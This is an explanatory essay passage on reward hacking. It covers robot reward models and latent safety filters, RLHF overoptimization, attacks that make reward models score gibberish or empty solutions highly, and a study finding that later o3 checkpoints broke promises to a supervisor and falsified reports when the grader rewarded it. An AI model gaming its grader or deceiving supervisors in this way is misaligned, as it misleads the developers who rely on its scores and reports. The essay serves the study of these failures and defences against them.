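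Even a model trained on robot data can make such mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a full score to a video that ends with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. It also gave a successful drawer opening only 2 out of 5. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that rewarding failures harms learning more than overlooking successes, because false rewards steer the policy toward the wrong behavior.

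### When success and failure rise together

A robot can exploit a learned reward model even while its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points. On a real arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent for the starting policy.

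The explanation is simple. Training of this kind often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty satisfies

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. Most failed attempts barely move anything and score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it replaces those attempts just as success does.

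The table below applies the formula to the starting rates from the drawer experiment. The scores are invented. Ordinary failures get 0.30, and the other two outcomes get 0.70 and 0.65. Each cell gives the success rate, then the wrong-drawer failure rate.

| Pressure | Success scores 0.70, wrong drawer 0.65 | Success scores 0.65, wrong drawer 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17%, 14% | 17%, 14% |
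| β = 0.5 | 28%, 21% | 26%, 23% |
| β = 0.1 | 64%, 32% | 40%, 55% |
| β = 0.01 | 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% |

The columns look alike under weak pressure, so an engineer who tracks only success would be satisfied with either. Under strong pressure, a difference of 0.05 determines whether the robot succeeds almost always or almost never. Real scores vary between attempts, but the example shows why a detector that is good enough for light training may be useless for heavy training.

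The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem because it averages the difficult failures with many easy ones. For attempts by the starting policy, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

Luo, Xu and colleagues turn the formula into a check that engineers can run before training. It compares a suspected failure's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. The check's prediction was right in all nine of their studies. In a cube-stacking study, they predicted which of three arrangements the training would exploit. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. However, someone first has to think of the failure and recognize it in the recordings.

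They also repaired the reward without retraining Robometer. They re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, then scored the new images. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. This works for a success detector because moving the upper drawer no longer earns any reward. It would be a serious mistake for a harm detector, because the new images would show a vase still standing after the robot had knocked it over.

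*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that another frozen reward model reduces exploitation. The model learns only from successful demonstrations. At each step it predicts how the latent state would change in a successful attempt, then bases the reward on how closely the actual change matches that prediction in direction and size. Exploits that look unlike a demonstration should earn little reward, but a better method that nobody has demonstrated might also earn little.

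A detector doesn't always have to change during training. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be more accurate when it is under more optimization pressure. They tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were accurate enough to choose between whole attempts. Moment-by-moment scores correlated more with how far along an attempt was than with whether the task's conditions held. No model signaled that the decisive camera view was missing, as it is when the pan hides the child's face.

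### Latent safety filters

A harm rule uses a detector to block actions, not to reward them. The latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues built is a close existing counterpart. It starts from the classifier ℓ described earlier, which scores safe latent states above zero and unsafe ones below. But a classifier of visible failures reacts too late if the robot has already made a spill unavoidable. The filter therefore also learns a safety value:

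V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

z is the current latent state, and z′ is the state the world model predicts after an action. V is the lowest safety score ℓ the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose the robot has just yanked the bag of candy. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is 0.8. Even with the best response, the predicted scores are 0.3 and then −0.5 as the candy falls out, so V is already −0.5.

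Control engineers call this calculation reachability analysis. Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot can learn it without spilling more candy. When the robot is running, another policy or a person proposes an action. If V for the predicted next state is above a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest safety value. The filter is therefore a strict limit, not a penalty added to the task objective.

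In a simulated driving task with a known exact solution, the filter's safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where this was possible. A version that was given the car's true position avoided it from 246.

In a second simulation, an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The task policy was trained with a penalty for knocking over the red blocks, but it still did so in 36 percent of 50 attempts. With the filter, this fell to 20 percent, and safe successes rose from 64 to 80 percent. In one recorded attempt, V fell below zero at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

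On a real robot arm, a policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one Skittle fell out. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colors, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

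These tests put little external optimization pressure on the filter, because neither the person nor the policies had trained to find actions that it would wrongly accept. The filter adds some pressure itself, because it searches for the action with the highest predicted safety and may find one that the world model wrongly predicts to be safe.

### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy give an example of such an error in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. A simulated car had to avoid a region that it had never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the prediction showed the car jumping out of the region and reappearing somewhere safe. The training data contained no examples of the failure, so the model produced a scene like those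 it was trained on.

A check on the predicted state alone misses this, because the predicted state looks familiar. In one test, a filter based on such a check recognized only 56 percent of unsafe states. The novelty scores that Tian and colleagues tried on planners failed for the same reason.

Seo and colleagues instead examine the step from one state to the next. They train several networks to predict this step and measure how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter counts the step as a failure:

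new safety score = min { ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. This filter recognized 95 percent of the unsafe states in the same test. The threshold comes from held-out recordings and ensures that the filter rarely flags familiar steps. It doesn't ensure that the filter catches every dangerous step.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off.

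| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Task not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Safety filter with network disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Safety filter with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating uncertain steps as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but the robot still failed in one attempt out of five and left more tasks unfinished. When the filter also reacted to randomness that more data could not remove (last row), it prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

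### When the latent state leaves something out

The networks can agree and still fail to detect a danger. Mootz and colleagues studied a planner that pushes a ball through a simulated maze with one movable block. The encoder in the planner's world model received images of the block but left the block out of its latent state. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter that used this latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

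Such a filter must either miss some collisions or refuse some safe pushes. To measure this tradeoff, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. Suppose a cell contains 90 safe pushes and 10 collisions. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid the collisions only by refusing all 100. The total number of safe pushes in mixed cells, those with both safe pushes and collisions, is therefore the fewest the filter can refuse while avoiding every recorded collision. In the planner's latent space, about 96 percent of safe pushes were in mixed cells. For a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the figure was about 45 percent.

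Real filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, so Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier on each latent state. They chose its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses known examples to limit future errors. For an allowed miss rate of 2 percent, they set the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score among 598 held-out collisions and refused every action that scored at least that high. The next table shows the share of safe actions each filter refused.

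| Allowed share of missed collisions | Planner's latent state | World model also trained on safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Using a separate encoder roughly halved the refusals at the 2 percent level, while adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter on the planner's latent state cut collisions to 4 percent of episodes, but it also cut the goals reached to 39 percent. With the separate encoder, collisions fell to 7 percent and the planner still reached 72 percent of the goals.

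The 2 percent limit is an average over all collisions, most of which involved walls. The filter that could not detect the block missed about 15 percent of the collisions it caused. A harm detector could similarly meet an overall limit while missing most cases of a rare injury.

The limit is also guaranteed only if future collisions resemble the ones used for calibration, which came from random pushes. The guarantee doesn't yet cover a planner that searches for actions the filter accepts, because such a planner doesn't choose pushes at random. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

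### Pessimism that adapts to mistakes

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows another way a filter can be wrong while reporting low uncertainty. Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks in Seo and colleagues' method had all learned the old speed, so their predictions still agreed and the uncertainty score stayed low until the car crashed.

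Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. After each step, they encode the new camera image and compute its distance from the state the model had predicted. They use recent errors to set a radius q, then evaluate the next action by the worst safety value within that distance of the predicted state z′:

pessimistic V = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ q

The radius grows when the model's errors are larger than expected and can shrink when its predictions are accurate. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

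Taking the minimum reverses the direction of the search, so it tends to find states that V underrates rather than overrates. The resulting errors are more often needless refusals than accidents. The method still misses the danger if V is too high for every state within the radius.

The guarantee is narrower than the word suggests. Over an episode of T steps, it limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from Cao and Bansal's simulated robot arm, the limit is

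30% + 17/T

with 95 percent probability. For an episode of 100 steps, the error may therefore exceed the radius on up to 47 percent of them. This is a worst-case figure, and the filter may do much better in practice. But the guarantee doesn't show that V or the classifier is correct, and it assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can break that assumption.

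If the encoder discards information about the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze, the difference between the predicted and encoded states can't show the block's position. The method may then detect an error only after the ball hits the block and moves unexpectedly.

In hardware tests, a robot arm replayed recorded motions that throw a tomato from a dustpan toward a trash can. When the world model received delayed camera images, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter.

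### What caution does to new behavior

Byrnes worried that penalizing unfamiliar situations would stop an AI from learning anything new. Small versions of this problem already occur. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the driving world model without any right turns, the filter classified as unsafe every state in which the car needed to turn right to avoid a collision. The turn was harmless and useful, but nothing in the data showed this.

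Cao and Bansal found a similar effect when they tested Seo and colleagues' filter on their simulated arm. Under changed conditions, the filter had the lowest failure rate but often stopped the arm from finishing, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and its safety policy could not get back to a familiar one. Cao and Bansal's own filter allows unfamiliar states as long as the predictions there remain accurate enough. It still left more tasks unfinished than usual, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

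People can widen the range of permitted behavior by demonstrating new actions and retraining the world model. Seo and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty score to choose what to explore. If retraining also changes the encoder, engineers have to refit the frozen harm detector or give it a separate encoder.

Cao and Bansal's approach needs less retraining, since the robot can move into unfamiliar territory and become more cautious when its predictions begin to fail. This works for hazards that cause prediction errors before they cause harm, such as a floor that makes the car go faster before it reaches an obstacle. It offers little protection when the first large prediction error occurs at the moment of injury.

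## Language reward models under increasing pressure

A language model can write thousands of answers in an afternoon, and a second model can score them all. Training a language model can therefore put more optimization pressure on a detector than training a robot arm, which can make fewer attempts in the same time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

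P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the reward model's score. A 1-point lead for answer A predicts that 73 percent of people prefer it, and a 3-point lead predicts 95 percent. Developers then typically freeze the reward model and train the language model, which is the policy here, to write answers that score higher.

A frozen reward model closely resembles a frozen harm detector and is convenient to test. Its weights don't change, so if scores rise while answers get worse, the cause is errors in the reward model. Errors in a world model can't be the cause, because the reward model scores the finished answer rather than a prediction. Researchers can also control the optimization pressure precisely by choosing how many answers to compare or how many training steps to run.

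### The gold-model experiment of 2022

Having people judge the answers at every level of pressure would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

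The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own weights change. For both methods, they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the initial policy by the square root of the KL divergence:

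d = √KL

For best-of-n sampling, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from the initial policy's average, closely followed these two formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how much optimization raises the gold score at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

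As an example with invented constants, take best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers compared (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The selected answer is best when it is chosen from 147 candidates, but no better than the policy's first answer when it is chosen from 24 million.

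The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times, under the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the reinforcement learning formula holds at that distance, a policy that peaks after 1,000 steps will have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

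Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

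A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring because it counts against the idea that a more capable optimizer always does more damage. But the comparison covers only two policies, both small by current standards.

Because the gold score falls, the proxy's errors must either have heavier tails than a bell curve or depend on the answer's quality. If they were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, as in the optimizer's curse example, optimization would never make answers worse.

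The experiment may understate the problem. The gold model and the proxies share a basic design, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If both overrate the same kind of bad answer, the gold score keeps rising as such answers become more common.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate detector for the policy to exploit. When GPT-4 judged the answers in place of a gold model, the share that beat a human-written answer followed Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, which fit with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for one known bias, a preference for long answers, did not solve the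 problem and may have made it worse.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that strong optimization moves a policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Storing the score in a separate file does not cause this problem.

### Process reward models under three kinds of pressure

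A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, for example in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such open models, two from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family.

The first experiments used no optimization and compared the scores of solutions before and after editing. Rewording a solution should not change its score, and it hardly did. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.15. The Qwen model also gave some of the corrupted solutions nearly full marks.

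Next they used gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens (word fragments) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They searched for the strings using eight solutions and tested them on eight others. Finally, they trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on problems from a difficult high school mathematics contest, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

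| Reward model | Score of flawed solutions, before and after adding 100 tokens | Score reached by reinforcement learning | Correct answers during that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 → 0.92 | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.32 → 0.38 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 → 0.25 | 1.0 | Fell to 0% |

The Qwen model's results are the most useful for anyone planning to certify a detector. The gradient search failed completely, so an engineer who ran only that test would have called the model robust. Reinforcement learning then reached a perfect score within 100 steps. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

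This works because the Qwen model detects the first wrong step, and a solution's score is the score of its worst step. A solution without any mathematics has no wrong steps. A harm detector that scores a plan by its worst predicted moment would similarly give the highest score to a plan in which the robot stands still. The task cost would penalize the robot for doing nothing, but the language-model policies had no second objective.

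With the Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out what it had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. About 43 percent of the gain therefore came from style. The rest survived rewording, but it was not evidence of correct reasoning either, because the policy still solved almost none of the training problems.

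The policy was small and the problems were hard, so it had little chance of earning a high score by solving them. A more capable policy, or a mix of easier problems, might have given better results. But a planner can be in the same position when no available plan is both useful and harmless.

### Meaningless text with high scores

The policies in those tests still wrote readable sentences. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, asked whether a reward model would also give high scores to obvious nonsense. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model, with its output set up so that the reward model received scrambled text. The attacker had access only to the reward model's scores, not its weights.

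The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 ordinary requests an average score of 17.5. After training, the attacker's nonsense averaged 43.8, and all 800 of its responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.6, and a jumble of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75. A second version of the attack averaged 33.6 and scored higher than GPT-5 in 97.6 percent of comparisons. Both versions also worked against a reward model built on a different language model.

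Random nonsense did not fool the main target. It scored −3.4 on average and never beat GPT-5. The attacker's own scrambled text started at −18.2, and its scores rose only as training went on. In a test on random unusual inputs, the detector would therefore have correctly rejected nonsense, just as an image classifier keeps its answer when random noise is added to an image.

Kwa and colleagues found no extreme errors in their limited search of a reward model, but this stronger search of a different model found scores far above those of good answers.

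Ordinary RLHF would be unlikely to produce this result. It starts from a policy that writes sensible text and usually penalizes large departures from that policy. Zhang, Huo and colleagues turned that penalty off. A planner that searches freely over actions is more like their attacker, unless its designers also keep it close to familiar behavior.

### Adversarial training of reward models

Developers can use such failures as training data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They expected these answers to be bad, because such a large disagreement suggests that the target is scoring an unfamiliar kind of answer wrongly.

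The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the answer with the higher score was worse in 100 percent of the sampled cases for one model, and in 83 and 79 percent for the other two. The faults differed from model to model. One gave high scores to answers without punctuation, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, which supports using a second detector. But a learned judge is not always a good substitute for a person. For the reward model with the 83 percent result, a large language model identified the worse answer only 24 percent of the time, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks can fool such judges too.

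To repair the reward model, they added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one, but their best answers were only slightly better. Adversarial training mainly delayed the decline, which still helps a developer who doesn't know exactly when to stop training. The process took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Adding many more adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

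The reward model may still have had errors when their own attack failed after two rounds. The attack finds only answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any error they share. It also produces only text that a language model would naturally write, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found high-scoring nonsense outside that range. However, they attacked other reward models, so their results don't show whether the repaired ones would have resisted. Similarly, the Go program KataGo was still vulnerable to a new attack after training on known ones.

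### Refreshing the reward model with human feedback

Some alignment researchers reply that RLHF does not need a robust reward model, only one that is accurate for answers like those the current policy writes. Suppose the reward model scores answers without punctuation highly, and the policy learns to write them. Human raters see some of these answers and mark them down, and the next version of the reward model no longer makes this mistake. It may still make thousands of others, but they do no harm as long as the policy doesn't write answers that trigger them. On this view, poor robustness only means that developers need more human labels.

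With the invented constants from the best-of-n example, optimizing against a single frozen reward model to d = 4 gains nothing, while stopping at d = 1 gains 0.75. If developers stop there, collect new labels, retrain the reward model and start again from the improved policy, four rounds gain 3.0. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the policy still has room to improve, but it shows why frequent small steps are safer than one large one. VICE, the method that relabels a robot's visited states as failures, relies on the same idea.

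The main dispute is over how many labels are needed. Language models have become more useful as RLHF has spread, which suggests that developers can afford enough labels for current purposes. Critics answer that most of this training brings out abilities the model already has. Teaching it to do something no person can do might take far more training steps, and if people have to correct most errors one by one, the cost of labeling could grow much faster than the benefit. New labels also can't correct a bad answer that fools the people labeling it as well as the reward model.

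The policy keeps earning reward for a bad habit until developers correct the reward model. Later training may remove the habit, or it may teach the policy to show it only where people won't notice. Developers could avoid this by returning the policy to an earlier saved version after each correction and repeating the training with the new reward model. This takes more compute, but the final policy never earns reward for the mistakes people found.

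Developers have also looked for ways to update reward models with less compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) say that fully retraining the reward model after every step takes too much compute. They keep most of the model frozen and update a small part of it throughout training, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. On a standard test of chat answers, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over ordinary training.

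Their method needs no new human labels, which is also its weakness. For each request, it treats the answer that currently scores highest as better and the one that scores lowest as worse. If the top answer is nonsense, the update trains the reward model to score it even higher. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

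The refreshing argument doesn't apply to a permanently fixed objective, because every refresh changes the detector's weights. Engineers could refresh the detector many times before release and then freeze it, which would make it accurate for the plans that the planner favored during testing. But LeCun's world model keeps learning after release, and each new task or faster processor can lead the planner to plans that nobody labeled.

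The reward model in RLHF also has a much easier job. Developers can release the policy without it once training ends, so it only needs to be right about the answers that shaped the policy. LeCun's planner uses the objective module for every decision it plans, so it can exploit an error missed in testing for as long as the robot is in use.

### Whether a trained model pursues the grader's approval

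The policies described so far exploited their reward models but may not have represented them. A policy can learn to drop punctuation simply because doing so earned reward. But training against a grader might also produce an agent that aims for a high rating, like the child in Turner's example who works for his mother's rating. Such an agent would look for the grader's errors on purpose.

This agent is hard to tell apart from one that shares the developer's goals, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards.

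They first write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, which state that the grader rewards one behavior and that some other party wants the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they give both copies the same task and compare:

gap = (rate of A when the grader rewards A and the developer wants B) − (rate of A when the grader rewards B and the developer wants A)

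A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to mention both parties because, in early trials where they mentioned only one, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model trying to please its users then looked like one trying to please the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party: the grader, the users, or the leadership of OpenAI. The gaps generally pointed to the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to its weak training and to a leaning the original model already had.

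They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
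|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the documents in both columns, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model lie. They made it mostly keep its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they described the leadership as caring more about finishing, so its good behavior in that condition depended on the grader. The gap also widened in a second task, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

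The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed little. On two of the four main sets, the increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain. In a separate experiment, an open model that had learned to cheat on coding tests was more sensitive to the grader than the original model, with an average gap of 86 points instead of 33.

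The o3 result is good evidence that one large training run made a model more responsive to its grader, but it may not hold for every run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a project for a training course and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on something about the training or the model.

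One candidate is the variety of training tasks. In the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments of this kind.

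An invented example shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each training step that rewards a habit multiplies its odds by 1.01, and training lasts 1,000 steps. In a single environment, the model could learn a habit that works only there or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Training multiplies the odds of both by about 21,000. If the same steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each specialized habit is rewarded in only 10 of them, which raises its odds by about 10 percent. The general habit is still rewarded in all 1,000, so it can overtake the specialized ones even if it began a thousand times rarer.

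The example assumes that wanting to satisfy the grader is the only motive that works everywhere. A sincere wish to do what the developer intends would work too, as long as the grader rewards it. Where the grader is wrong, only the motive of satisfying the grader earns the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favor, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

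Errors in the reward model therefore matter to Turner's proposal in two ways. They can teach an agent particular bad habits, and they can favor an agent that works for the rating over one that wants to work hard. An engineer who replaces LeCun's planner with an agent that has learned good values still needs a training signal accurate enough to produce those values.

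## Rewards read from a model's own internal features

When a language model writes a false date, its activations, the numbers its layers compute along the way, may already carry signs that the date is doubtful. Researchers try to detect such signs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. The simplest kind computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and p is the estimated probability that a concept is present. The detector with weights (1, 0) in the rotation example was nearly a probe of this kind.

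A probe doesn't have to learn a concept from scratch, because the larger model has already learned it from far more data than any labeling project could supply. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) adds that a probe's small size gives it fewer ways to fit its labels by accident, and that models often represent concepts they can't state accurately. A fixed objective module that reads a world model's latent states has the same appeal, because if the world model has a good concept of injury, engineers only need to find it.

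### Rewarding corrections

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, developed reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The method trains a language model to correct its own hallucinations, meaning false claims presented as fact. The researchers started with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

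A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether a claim was hallucinated. When the second probe flagged a claim, the policy had to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. In one answer, the policy called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, then corrected the number to seven.

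Two more probes supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. Gemini's grades served as their training labels too. The full reward is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma reads the text and scores its legibility and relevance. Because the three scores are multiplied, gibberish that scores well on the probe should still get a low reward. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

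### A frozen copy for the probe to read

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by writing something different. If the probes read the policy's own activations, training could also raise the reward by changing how the policy represents a bad correction, without improving the correction.

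This design prevents drift, as freezing both the encoder and the detector does in LeCun's module, but the policy can still produce text that the probe misclassifies.

### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their whole system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. In this system, the policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes help choose one.

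| What happened to the original hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|
| The trained policy no longer produced them, even without corrections | 10% |
| They disappeared because earlier corrections in the answer made the later text more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolved them | 13% |
| They remained | 42% |

The original Gemma, given the same alarms and allowed to insert its own corrections, already achieved a reduction of about 31 percent. Reinforcement learning and choosing among 32 responses account for the other 27 points, approximately.

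The policy did not exploit the reward by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers on qualities such as clarity and completeness, and preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9 percent of them.

### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes again after training, this time on the trained policy's own activations. The probes chose among the 32 responses about as well as they did with the frozen copy's activations. This comparison used a single training run.

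The alarm probes also had to work on the trained policy, though their scores had never been part of the reward. Of the claims they flagged, 85 percent were false, but they missed 44 percent of the false claims. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, presents the probes' continued usefulness for monitoring as one of the main results.

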